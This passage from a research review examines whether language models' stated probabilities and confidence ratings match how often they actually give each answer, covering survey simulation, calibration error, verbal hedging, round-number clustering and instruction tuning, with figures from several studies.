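| Stated, version B | 28/41/31 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

Versions A and B describe the population equally well. Version A overstates support for "agree", but by less than the sampled answers do. Version B understates it, and is nearly three times as far from the sampled answers as Version A is.

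We can't tell from the distances which distribution is flatter. If the model's answers had instead split 4/53/43, their TV from people would still be 0.46, but their normalized entropy would be 0.75, so version A would be sharper than the answers. To compare flatness, we need to measure the spread of each distribution, as *Speak vs. Know* and the airport pilot do.

Jang and colleagues compared answers and descriptions directly, which shows how loose the limits are in practice. Qwen3 8B's pooled answers had a mean TV distance of 0.465 from the polls, and its descriptions had a mean of 0.240, so the gap between answers and descriptions could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.71. The measured gap was 0.51, more than twice the 0.23 obtained by subtracting one distance from the other.

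The limits become useful when one of the distributions is very close to people's. Wasserstein distance obeys the same inequality, so they apply to the single-round games too. Gemini 3.1 Pro described people best, with a distance of 5.4, and had a distance of 21.3 when playing, so its descriptions and moves were between 16 and 27 points apart. Centaur described people worst, with a distance of 32.3, and had a distance of 16.9 when playing, which puts its gap between 15 and 49 points.

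### Is the flat statement wrong?

A flat distribution that a model states for a group can be correct even if the model gives the same answer every time, because the answers may come from a prompt about one typical member, such as "a typical respondent from Mongolia" in the study by Liu and colleagues. None of the studies had the model estimate how often it would choose each option on repeated runs of the same prompt, so none shows a model misjudging its own behavior.

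It is less clear how much a simulated person's answers should vary. Thousands of Americans share the same race, sex, age group, education, income bracket and party, and they don't all think alike. The answers should differ from run to run if the prompt is meant to draw one of these people at random, but should mostly stay the same if it is meant to describe a single individual. A description with these six facts fits both purposes, but survey researchers who pool the answers are relying on the prompt to draw people at random.

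As descriptions of groups, the stated distributions are somewhat too flat, so they overstate how divided people are. Their normalized entropy differed from that of the respondents by 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the model. The token probabilities understate the division by much more, with differences of 0.25 to 0.67.

A model's stated distribution can be about as spread out as people's answers even if the model doesn't know what those people think. Mongolia's high score, mentioned earlier, is an example. A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues also found surprisingly close agreement between Mongolian opinion and the stated distributions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They suggested that the model might have picked up indirect evidence about Mongolia from regional media or texts in other languages. A simpler explanation is that Mongolian opinion is spread almost evenly over the options. In *Speak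 vs. Know*, OLMo scored 0.89 out of 1 for both Mongolia and the United States. An even spread, which requires no knowledge of either country, scores 0.86 for Mongolia and 0.80 for the United States, so OLMo's description added much more for the United States.

The airport study has no human data, but disagreement between its models suggests that a plausible spread does little to guarantee accuracy. Huang and colleagues gave the same 20 traveler profiles to the 70B and 405B versions of Llama. The two models' distributions were similarly concentrated, with about 17% on the top destination, but that destination was the same for only 30% of the profiles. For the rest, at most one model's top destination can have matched that of real travelers.

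### Mixing the two distributions

Researchers who simulate a survey may want a single distribution that describes the group and still has the model's actual favorite answer at the top. Liu and colleagues build one by taking a weighted average:

mixture = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated distribution

The mixture equals the stated distribution when w is 0 and the token probabilities when w is 1. Suppose a model's stated probabilities are 60/30/10 for "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", and its token probabilities are 8/91/1. With a w of 0.3, the mixture is about 44/48/7, which makes "neutral" the most probable answer. For any w below about 0.27, "agree" would remain the most probable.

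The researchers choose the w that minimizes the sum of two penalties. The first is the TV between the mixture and the stated distribution, which equals w times the TV between the two original distributions, so it grows with w. The second is the number of points by which the model's favorite answer trails the top answer in the mixture, or zero if the favorite is on top. This second penalty is multiplied by λ. If λ is 0, the best w is 0. As λ rises, w rises too, and more of the model's favorites come out on top.

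For each model, they chose the λ that maximized the share of questions on which the mixture's top answer matched the model's favorite, minus the mixture's TV from the survey results. The top answers then matched on 96% of questions, up from 72% for the stated distributions alone, while the average TV from the survey results rose from 0.29 to 0.34. The token probabilities had an average TV of about 0.51, which we calculated from the paper's scores. So the mixture loses less than a quarter of the stated distributions' advantage over the token probabilities and removes most of the disagreements about the top answer.

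Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the purpose. The formula gives one percentage point of agreement the same weight as one point of TV, and that weighting is a choice. Someone who only wants to estimate public opinion is better served by the stated distribution, since the mixture is further from people's answers on average. But Mongolia's rank for OLMo falls from second to tenth when the mixture replaces the stated distribution, which suggests that the method removes some of the undeserved credit for flatness.

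The mixture is also a poor guide to how often the model gives each answer. In the example, it correctly ranks "neutral" first but assigns it only 48%, while the model would choose it in about 91% of runs at a temperature of 1. The mixture's TV from the token probabilities is still 0.43, down from 0.61 for the stated distribution.

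## Is a model too sure of a single answer to a factual question?

On opinion questions, the distribution a model states is usually flatter than the distribution of its actual answers. On factual questions, the mismatch can go either way, depending on what we ask the model to state. When asked how confident it is in one answer, a model can state a probability far above the share of runs in which it gives that answer. But it often includes answers it hardly ever gives if we ask it to list every plausible one.

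### Rating one answer

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for five small instruction-tuned models, each with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On the hardest of the five tasks, a set of ten-option exam questions called MMLU-Pro, the models got 16% to 29% right.

For each question, the researchers had the model answer with a single letter and recorded that letter's token probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of all valid letters added up to 1. In a follow-up call, they asked the model for its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Depending on the model, the average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the average token probability and 60 to 78 points above the share of correct answers.

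The table shows the *expected calibration error* on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points. To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

| Model | Correct answers | Error of token probability | Error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 49.7 | 78.3 |
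| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | 31.5 | 67.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 19.2 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 8.5 | 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 12.5 | 70.7 |

If a model is overconfident in every group, this error equals its average confidence minus the share correct. On that assumption, Mistral stated an average confidence of about 98% in letters it would choose in about 40% of runs.

A model's stated probability that an answer is correct can reasonably be higher than how often it gives that answer, as in the earlier example of prime numbers. But more than 70% of these letters were wrong, so the stated confidence was much too high compared with either accuracy or sampling frequency.

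The rescaling doesn't explain the gap, because without it the token probabilities would have been lower and the gap wider. The gap was also in the same direction for every model with a differently worded prompt that asked for a percentage. But the averages leave out prompts for which fewer than 80% of the replies contained a readable number, which left only two or three of the five versions of each question. With one wording, Mistral gave a readable number in 0.2% of its replies about movie reviews.

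In the other four tasks, which were easier, the models judged whether a movie review was positive and whether one sentence followed from another, identified the topic of a news story, and answered school science questions. On these tasks, the calibration error of stated confidence ranged from about 30 points lower than that of token probability to about 30 points higher. We can't tell from these differences which of the two confidences was higher.

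Many models state 80% to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Such a model will look well calibrated on easy questions and badly overconfident on hard ones, which limits what we can conclude from the better results of newer models. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the stated confidence of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had calibration errors of only 3 and 5 points, but they got 91% and 92% of the questions right, which left little room for overconfidence.

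### How sure does the answer sound?

Most people judge how sure a model is from its wording and never ask it for a probability. Several studies therefore compare how sure an answer sounds with how often the model gives that answer when asked repeatedly.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the measure that later studies adapted. The *decisiveness* of a claim is the probability that a reader would give it, judging only from the wording of the reply. The model's *confidence* in the claim is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict it, which is close to a sampling frequency. For a reply with one claim:

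faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes "I think it was 1961", which a reader takes to mean it is 60% sure, and 19 of the 20 further answers agree. The decisiveness is 0.60, the confidence is 0.95 and the faithfulness is 0.65. Yona and colleagues used another language model, Gemini Ultra, to estimate decisiveness and spot contradictions.

Researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini on factual questions from PopQA, which includes many about obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even on questions where they gave different answers when asked repeatedly.

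The researchers sorted the replies into ten bands by confidence and averaged the faithfulness of the bands, so every level of confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 on this measure, and the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when they were uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. Even then, the hedges were only weakly related to consistency, because models hedged on some answers they repeated reliably and sounded certain of some they didn't.

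A model can score 0.5 even if its typical answer sounds less than 50 points too sure. For example, if a model always sounds certain and 80% of its further answers agree on average, the average gap is 20 points. A model can also score above 0.5 without hedging in the right places. If it sounded 50% sure of every answer, it would score 0.75, because it would be off by an average of 25 points across the bands.

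The definition also treats a hedge as a report of how often the model would repeat its answer, while a reader takes it to mean how likely the answer is to be right. If a model always gives the same answer and says "probably" each time, the measure counts the hedge as unnecessary, even though the answer may well be wrong.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in three open models, Tülu 3 8B and two sizes of OLMo 2. On PopQA, the models scored 0.52 to 0.53 with an ordinary prompt and 0.55 to 0.59 when told to express uncertainty. The researchers then trained the models to match their wording to their consistency. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and worked out what share of the other nine didn't contradict each answer. They rewrote the answer with a phrase that matched this share, such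 as "very likely" for 80% to 90% or "unlikely" for 20% to 30%. After training on the rewritten answers, the models scored 0.71 to 0.79 on new questions.

Constant hedging would score 0.75, so those scores alone are not convincing. But the larger OLMo model, which scored 0.78, used the whole range of phrases. Assigning the same mix of phrases at random would have scored only about 0.64, so its hedges did follow its consistency to some extent. Training changed its answers little, since the total variation distance between the answers before and after training was only slightly larger than the distance between two sets of samples from the untrained model.

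The trained model's replies can be odd to read. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. In 34% of its replies on PopQA, it offered an answer and called it impossible, the term for answers that at most 10% of the other samples support. Such a reply may accurately describe how often the model gives that answer when sampled, but most users would rather read "I don't know".

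*MetaFaith* (2025) tried to improve faithfulness through prompts alone, and Eikema and colleagues describe the gains as slight. Its confidence figures are not sampling frequencies, because it obtained the repeated answers by beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing at random.

Some models sound less sure than their consistency warrants. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They cut the reasoning off before a given step, drew ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original step. They compared this consistency with the model's decisiveness, or how sure it sounded. Averaged over five sets of questions, QwQ-32B did not sound sure enough, with a decisiveness of 0.63 and a consistency of 0.76. DeepSeek-R1-8B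 sounded slightly too sure, with 0.72 and 0.68, but its results varied by task. It sounded too sure on competition mathematics (0.83 against 0.73) and not sure enough on legal questions (0.67 against 0.75).

These averages are a poor guide to individual pieces of reasoning, where the correlation between decisiveness and consistency was only 0.10. When Gani and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities instead, the correlation was 0.63, so the result depends heavily on the measure. Because all ten continuations start from the same reasoning, their consistency doesn't measure how often fresh runs would reach the same answer.

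Training on written reasoning can make a model sound less sure without lowering its measured confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level science questions, the trained version scored 0.46 for decisiveness, compared with 0.80 for the original, because it wrote many more doubts and corrections. Its score on a confidence measure computed from internal states was slightly higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.84.

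### Asking for every plausible answer

A confidence rating covers one answer, while a summary can describe the whole sampled distribution. For example, a model might write that the first Australian prime minister was most likely Edmund Barton but could also have been Andrew Fisher. *SelfReflect* scores how well such a summary matches the model's repeated answers. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the question 50 times and keep the answers.
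2. Draw another answer and hide one word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."
3. Show a second model, the judge, the question, the summary and the incomplete answer. Record the probability it gives to every possible missing word.
4. Do the same with the 50 real answers in place of the summary.
5. Flatten both distributions with a temperature of 5 and compute the total variation distance between them.
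6. Repeat for each significant word of 50 new answers to each of 1,000 questions, and average the distances.

If the summary contains the same information as the 50 answers, the judge makes the same predictions from both and the score is 0. The score rises if the summary omits an alternative, includes an invented one, or indicates the wrong answer as the most common.

The score passed several checks. In 93% of pairs, it was higher for a good summary than for one that left out some possibilities or details. It also agreed with the majority choice of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). On multiple-choice questions, where the true frequencies are easy to count, its average over 1,000 questions ranked different kinds of summary correctly, though scores on single questions were noisier.

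The researchers used it to test 16 instruction-tuned models on three sets of factual questions. They compared each model's plain answer with two kinds of summary it wrote without seeing any samples, one written directly and one written after reasoning about the possible answers. At least one of the summaries beat the plain answer by at least 0.001 for only three of the 16 models. Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.091 with the plain answer, 0.094 with the direct summary and 0.096 with the summary after reasoning.

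They also tested four reasoning models, whose summaries all scored worse than a plain answer. Two scored worse by 9 and 12 thousandths, but those results aren't evidence about self-description. The researchers couldn't switch off reasoning in these two models, so they drew the sample answers from a different model, Qwen2.5 32B. The other two models summarized their own answers and scored worse by only 1 and 3 thousandths.

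A plain answer is a good summary when the model always gives the same answer, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half of the questions. To see where Qwen's summaries went wrong, the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check 500 questions from each set. Gemini sorted the summaries with reasoning by whether they named one answer or several, and judged whether Qwen's repeated answers agreed, allowing for one or two exceptions.

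| Questions | Repeated answers varied | Summary named several answers | Summary named several, though repeated answers agreed | Summary named one, though repeated answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 16% | 62% | 49% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 75% | 40% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | 78% | 89% | 20% | 9% |
| All three | 46% | 75% | 36% | 7% |

On 36% of all questions, the summary included alternatives with little or no support in the samples. A plain answer never does that, but it leaves out real alternatives whenever the repeated answers vary, which they did on 46% of questions. Which error is more common depends on how hard the questions are. Unsupported alternatives were far more common than omissions on TriviaQA, the easiest of the three sets, while omissions were more common on SimpleQA, the hardest.

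The summaries included several answers on 85% of the questions where the model's answers varied and on 67% of those where its answers agreed. *SelfReflect* describes the summaries as nearly independent of whether the answers varied, but these figures show a modest connection.

Even when the summary and the samples both show uncertainty, they may contain different candidate answers. When asked when the Colombian town of Valdivia was founded, the model gave ten different dates in ten runs. Its summary named two dates in 1679, neither of which was among the ten. In another case, all ten runs dated the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition to 1988, but the summary added that it could have been as early as 1986.

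The wording of the prompt may account for part of the failure. The instruction was to summarize "all possible answers to this question", with no mention of what the model itself would say in repeated runs. A model could follow that instruction well by listing answers that seem plausible in general. The longer summaries contained the correct answer slightly more often than plain answers did (74% of cases compared with 71%), so the extra alternatives were of some use to a reader.

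Giving the model samples to summarize worked much better. With 20 of its own answers in the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B scored 84, and 15 of the 16 models scored higher than with their plain answers. On a separate set of questions, the large Qwen model's summaries scored 88, compared with 90 for summaries written by people. At least the larger models can describe a distribution accurately when the prompt includes samples from it. This doesn't require knowledge of their own behavior, since the answers could have come from any model.

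*SelfReflect* trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries of real samples to see if it could learn to write such summaries without samples. Its scores improved on the training questions but not consistently on new ones. Eikema and colleagues, by contrast, found that learned hedges carried over to two other sets of questions. The two studies used different models, training data and tasks. A hedge describes one answer that the model has already chosen, while a summary has to supply all the others too.

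### Why does the form of the question matter?

In early work on instruction-tuned models, the form of the question already made a large difference. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of getting a confidence score for an answer and compared the scores with how often the answers were correct. One way was to ask the question ten times and use the share of runs that gave the most common answer. The others were to ask the model for one or more guesses, with a probability for each, either in the same reply or in a second turn. When there were several guesses, the paper scored only the one with the highest probability. The table gives GPT-3.5's calibration errors (0 is perfect) on trivia, science exam questions and questions based on common misconceptions.

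| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten runs | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess, rated in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, rated in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses, rated in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Four guesses, rated in a second turn | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |

A probability stated with a single guess was better calibrated than the sampling frequency. This was also true of GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on all three sets, but not always of two early Claude models. In 2026, Meyer and colleagues also found that stated confidence was better calibrated, with errors of 3 and 5 points, compared with 6 and 14 points for agreement among three further answers. When the stated probability and the sampling frequency differ, the stated probability may therefore be the better guide to whether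 an answer is correct.

Asking for four guesses reduced the error further, especially on the two harder sets. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. A simpler possibility is that a model dividing its confidence among four candidates will usually state a lower figure for the top one. Lower figures tend to reduce an overconfident model's error even if the model is no better at judging which of its answers are right.

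Their results mostly favor the simpler explanation. They also computed the errors after adjusting all of a method's confidences with a single temperature, which removes a general tendency to be too high. On SciQ, GPT-4's error fell from 0.201 with one guess to 0.056 with four. After the adjustment, they were 0.084 and 0.059, so most of the advantage disappeared. The extra guesses also didn't make the confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A measure of accuracy that drops the least confident answers first was slightly lower with four guesses (0.815) than with one (0.843).

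Reasoning may lower confidence in a similar way, by bringing up alternatives before the model states a number. Podolak and Verma, in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Forcing it to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more informative, even on simple factual questions. They suggest that reasoning lets the model explore its possible answers, as repeated sampling does. Tian and colleagues saw no such benefit from reasoning in the older models they tested.

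A common explanation for high ratings is that a model tends to endorse an answer when it is shown no alternatives and the conversation has already treated that answer as its own. Some of the evidence fits this. GPT-3.5 was worse calibrated on all three sets when it rated its single guess in a second turn, and the small models tested by Karmakar and Chatterjee gave their very high ratings in a follow-up call. But worse calibration doesn't necessarily mean higher ratings, and Karmakar and Chatterjee didn't test a version in which the models gave the answer and rating together.

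DeepSeek Flash is a counterexample. When Meyer and colleagues asked it to rate its own answers in a separate call, it gave them a 78% chance of being correct on average, but 91% were correct. Its ratings were much closer to its actual accuracy when it gave them along with the answers. Rating answers separately can therefore lower a model's confidence as well as raise it.

The evidence is better that asking a model for alternatives leads it to produce them. The *SelfReflect* prompts told the model to give just one answer if only one was clear, but Qwen2.5 72B still named several on two thirds of the questions where its own sampled answers agreed. For 11 of the 16 models, the summaries also matched the samples less well when the prompt made the model reason about possible answers first. But these results don't show how the same model would have rated its answers one at a time. Researchers could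 test both explanations together by taking an answer that a model gives in 80% of runs and another that it gives in 10%, having the model rate each one alone, and then having it divide 100% between them.

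## Are stated probabilities pulled toward round numbers?

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that when models rated their confidence in an answer, most ratings were multiples of 5 and lay between 80% and 100%. Newer models do the same. But rounding can explain only a small part of the gap between stated probabilities and how often models give each answer, except for rare answers.

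### Which numbers do models write?

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 exam questions, school math problems and questions about common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. If models used the whole scale evenly, 21% of their ratings would be multiples of 5.

| Model | Multiples of 5 | Distinct values used | Most common value (share of ratings) | Correct when it gave that value |
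|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 21 | 95 (42%) | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 17 | 100 (68%) | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 28 | 90 (36%) | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.1% | 24 | 90 (39%) | 76% |
| Qwen3 235B | 92.1% | 19 | 95 (51%) | 83% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.3% | 15 | 100 (56%) | 71% |

The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. This pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures, some of which look wrong. The paper gives the entropy of GPT-5.2's ratings as 1.42 bits, but any distribution with 42% of ratings on the most common value and 85% on the three most common has at least 1.8 bits. For all six models, overconfidence at the most common value also rises by exactly 4 points from each set of questions to the next, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

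Other studies found similar clustering. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3 32B judged whether 872 movie reviews were positive. It used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. Across four classification tasks, the five most common values made up 92% of ratings for Qwen3 and 96% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning lowered these shares only to 89% and 90%. The most common rating was lower in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), in which models from seven providers scored texts and rated their confidence in each score. About 30% of the confidence ratings were exactly 0.80, and more than four fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95.

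Dai and Wang also changed the limits of the scale to test whether models would still choose round numbers when those numbers no longer marked convenient points on it. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of 5 made up 58% to 68% of the ratings, although they are only 19% of the whole numbers in that range. Between 9% and 21% of the ratings were well outside the scale.

A scale from 0 to 97 gives clearer evidence. On the usual scale, Gemini rated its confidence at 100 for about two thirds of the questions, so with a maximum of 97 it should often have written 97. But 94% of its ratings were multiples of 5, so at most 6% were 97. It must have written 95 or a lower round number instead, or written 100 despite the limit. The paper's count of invalid ratings excludes small overshoots, so it would not include any 100s.

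### Coarse ratings and decision thresholds

Clustered ratings make it harder to choose a confidence threshold. Suppose a company wants 98% accuracy on the movie reviews and plans to have a person check the answers Qwen3 is least confident in. At one threshold, the person checks 23.6% of the answers, and the rest are 97.9% accurate. At the next threshold, the person checks 39.7%, and the rest are 98.7% accurate. The company has no option in between because Qwen3 never gave a rating between those two thresholds.

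The practical harm is smaller than this suggests, because the company can treat answers with the same rating differently. We can work out from the paper's counts that the 140 answers between the two thresholds contained about seven errors. Sending a random 22 of these answers to a person would raise the expected accuracy of all unchecked answers to 98%, with only 26% of all answers checked.

Merdjanovska and colleagues instead calculate finer ratings from token probabilities. Qwen3 writes each digit as a separate token, so they take a weighted average of the possible digits in each position. If the first digit of a written 95 had a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 8, and the second was certain to be 5, the rating becomes 91. For the movie reviews, the method produced 630 distinct values and reached 98% accuracy with 28.1% of answers checked. Over all four tasks, the new ratings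 were only slightly better than the written ones at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.670 compared with 0.661 on a measure where chance is 0.5.

Sampling frequencies are coarse too if there are few runs. The researchers ran each prompt four times, so the share of runs with the most common label could only be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. This share ranked first among five confidence measures when they drew straight lines between the available thresholds, and last when they used only the thresholds themselves. The way researchers treat ties can therefore reverse the result of a comparison between stated confidence and sampling frequency.

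### High ratings are a separate problem

Models also give high ratings on scales where rounding can have little effect. In *PRAIB* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of scientific papers, most models rated their confidence 4 or 5 almost every time on a scale from 1 to 5. When Merdjanovska and colleagues gave Qwen3 a scale from 0 to 9, most of its ratings were 8 or 9.

Rounding to the nearest multiple of 5 changes a rating by at most 2.5 points, far too little to explain the overconfidence in the table. When Gemini stated 100%, it was right 79% of the time, a gap of 21 points, and at least 18 of those points must have another cause.

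The gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it repeats an answer is too large for rounding alone to explain. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports both measures for the same questions. For two Qwen2.5 models, average stated confidence was 23 to 27 points higher than average agreement among sampled answers. The gap was 24 to 25 points even on questions with only one correct answer.

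### Do other scales or formats help?

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. It has 21 values, as many as there are multiples of 5 from 0 to 100, so it offers no more detail than models already use. Even so, all seven models tested on it were slightly better at giving higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. On a measure that adjusts for question difficulty, where 1 is ideal, GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 and Qwen3 30B from 0.62 to 0.68.

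*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports a preregistered analysis in which less familiar scales made models' answers less accurate. Four models solved probability problems with exact answers, such as the chance that a person has a disease after a positive test. Replacing the scale from 0 to 100 with one from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 increased their average error by 6.8 to 11.5 points. When the problem used percentages, the share of replies that repeated one of its numbers fell from 31% to about 1%, but this did not make the answers more accurate. Converting a probability into thirteenths or fifteenths takes extra arithmetic, which may explain the errors.

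Another approach is to ask the model for five estimates with weights and average them. In one example, a model gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. It had given 2% when asked for a single number, so the average looks more precise but is practically the same estimate. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, this format reduced the share of answers at the very ends of the scale in all 15 model configurations, by 7 to 39 percentage points.

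Such answers are less extreme, but they aren't always more accurate. On Jhang's disease-test problems, the average error was 5.1 points for a single estimate, 7.8 for five estimates and 10.5 for five with weights. Working through the arithmetic first reduced the error to 0.8. On a simpler task that combined the success rates of two groups, the error fell from 7.9 points for a single estimate to 0.1 for five estimates and 2.1 for five with weights.

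### Can confidences add up to more than 100%?

The confidences that models state for several candidate answers often add up to more than 100%, which is contradictory when only one of the answers can be right.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a small Qwen2.5 model answer each question several times and write down its confidence in each answer. They averaged the confidences for each distinct answer and added up the averages. The totals exceeded 100% on kinds of questions that the model wasn't trained on.

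A second version of the model was trained with a penalty equal to the square of the difference between its confidence and the outcome, so a confidence of 90% in a wrong answer reduced the reward by 0.81 points. After this training, the totals were close to 100% on familiar questions. They were still too high on unfamiliar ones, but less so than before.

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) generated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and asked Qwen3 8B separately whether each was correct. They measured its confidence in each candidate as the token probability of "Yes", rescaled against that of "No". They then added up the confidences for each question, giving less weight to candidates that meant the same thing. The totals often exceeded 1 and were higher on average for questions that the model got wrong.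 Rounding can't explain the excess, because the model didn't write any numbers in this test.

They suggest that a model with little knowledge of a subject becomes more likely to accept a claim because the prompt contains it. For example, it might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that the same actor was born in 1990. When the confidences for competing claims added up to more than 1, dividing each by their total reduced the calibration error from 24 to 17 points. Having the model rate all the candidates in one reply can hide the problem, because the model can use arithmetic to make the numbers add up.

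If a model's stated probabilities for different answers add up to more than 100%, we know without measuring its sampling frequencies that the two don't match, because the frequencies can't total more than 100%. For example, if the stated probabilities of ten answers total 150%, they exceed the frequencies by at least 50 points overall. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 5 could account for at most 25 of those points.

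### Why round numbers?

One likely cause is how people use round numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people treat multiples of 5 as round and read them as approximate. Someone may say 50 when the true figure is 47, while 52 suggests a precise count. People also choose round numbers when they don't know the exact value. A model that learned this convention would sensibly write 80% to express a rough level of confidence.

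A model might also favor round numbers because they are common in its training text, whatever they mean there. This explanation is hard to separate from the first, because the human convention is one reason round numbers are common. Frequency wouldn't explain every bias toward particular numbers, such as GPT-4o's tendency to answer 7 when asked for a random digit.

The third possible cause is how a model splits numbers into tokens. If 95 is one token and 94 is two, the model may produce 95 more readily. But Qwen3 splits both into two single-digit tokens and still favors 95, so a model can favor round numbers even when they aren't single tokens.

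No study here has tested these causes directly. Dai and Wang examined the five most likely tokens where two models wrote their confidence. On a 0–100 scale, multiples of 5 had 92% of the probability for Llama 4 Maverick and 94% for Qwen3 235B. On a 0–20 scale, they had 67% and 70%, although they make up only 24% of that scale. Dai and Wang consider this consistent with models favoring numbers that appear often in training text. But they didn't count the numbers in any training text, so the result shows only that the preference exists before a token is drawn. Jhang mentions all three causes as reasons to vary the scale, but the experiments can't tell them apart.

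### How much of the gap can rounding explain?

Suppose a model's stated probabilities were its sampled probabilities, each rounded to the nearest multiple of 5%. Each probability would change by at most 2.5 percentage points. With five options, the absolute differences would add up to at most 12.5 points, so the total variation distance, which is half that sum, would be at most 0.0625, ignoring any adjustment to make the total 100%. If the rounded numbers already total 100%, the limit is 0.05. For example, rounding 52.5/22.5/12.5/7.5/5 to 55/25/10/5/5 reaches this limit.

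In the survey experiment by Jang and colleagues, the distance between a model's pooled answers and its stated distributions was 0.51 for one small model and 0.56 for another. Rounding could account for at most about an eighth of these distances.

This limit assumes that the model rounds to the nearest multiple of 5. If it writes 95% whether its sampling frequency is 60% or 99%, the error can be much larger, but the cause is a failure to tell the cases apart rather than rounding. Models may also round less when they state a whole distribution, which the studies of confidence ratings didn't examine. The stated distribution for a traveler from Indianapolis covered 19 airports. If every probability had been a multiple of 5, the top airport could have had at most 10%. Top destinations in that study typically had about 17%, so some of the airports probably had less than 5%.

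Rounding matters much more for rare answers. If a model gives an answer once in 500 runs, its frequency is 0.2%, and a model that uses only multiples of 5 has to state 0% or 5%. Stating 0% implies that the answer never occurs, although it would appear about 2,000 times in a million runs, and 5% is 25 times too high. The errors also add up when a question has many possible answers. With 50 equally likely answers, each has a probability of 2%, which rounds to 0%. To reach a total of 100%, the model could give 5% to 20 of them and 0% to the other 30, for a total variation distance of 0.60.

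None of these studies measures how much rounding adds to the gap between stated probabilities and sampling frequencies on the same items. Merdjanovska and colleagues collected both for the same texts but compared each only with the correct labels. Their four runs are also too few to detect an error of 2.5 points. A direct test would need at least several hundred runs per question. Researchers could then round the sampling frequencies to the nearest 5% and check how much closer this brings them to the stated probabilities.

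## How do base and instruction-tuned models differ?

Instruction tuning can change how often a model gives each answer, the probabilities it states, or both. When a prompt specifies how often to give each answer, base and tuned models can both describe that distribution, but tuned models are much worse at sampling from it. When a model rates its confidence in an answer, tuning tends to raise the rating and concentrate the model's answers on fewer options, so the gap between the rating and the answer's frequency can grow, shrink or change direction.

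### GPT-4o and prescribed distributions

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, seven distributions to follow and made 200 separate calls for each at a temperature of 1. When they told it to produce A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A every time, and when they swapped the two probabilities, it always answered B.

Another prompt asked for 1 or 5 with equal probability and ruled out 2, 3 and 4. GPT-4o gave the same permitted number in all 200 calls. Of the seven targets, it matched only "always output 5". On the other six, its most common answer made up 94% to 100% of the calls.

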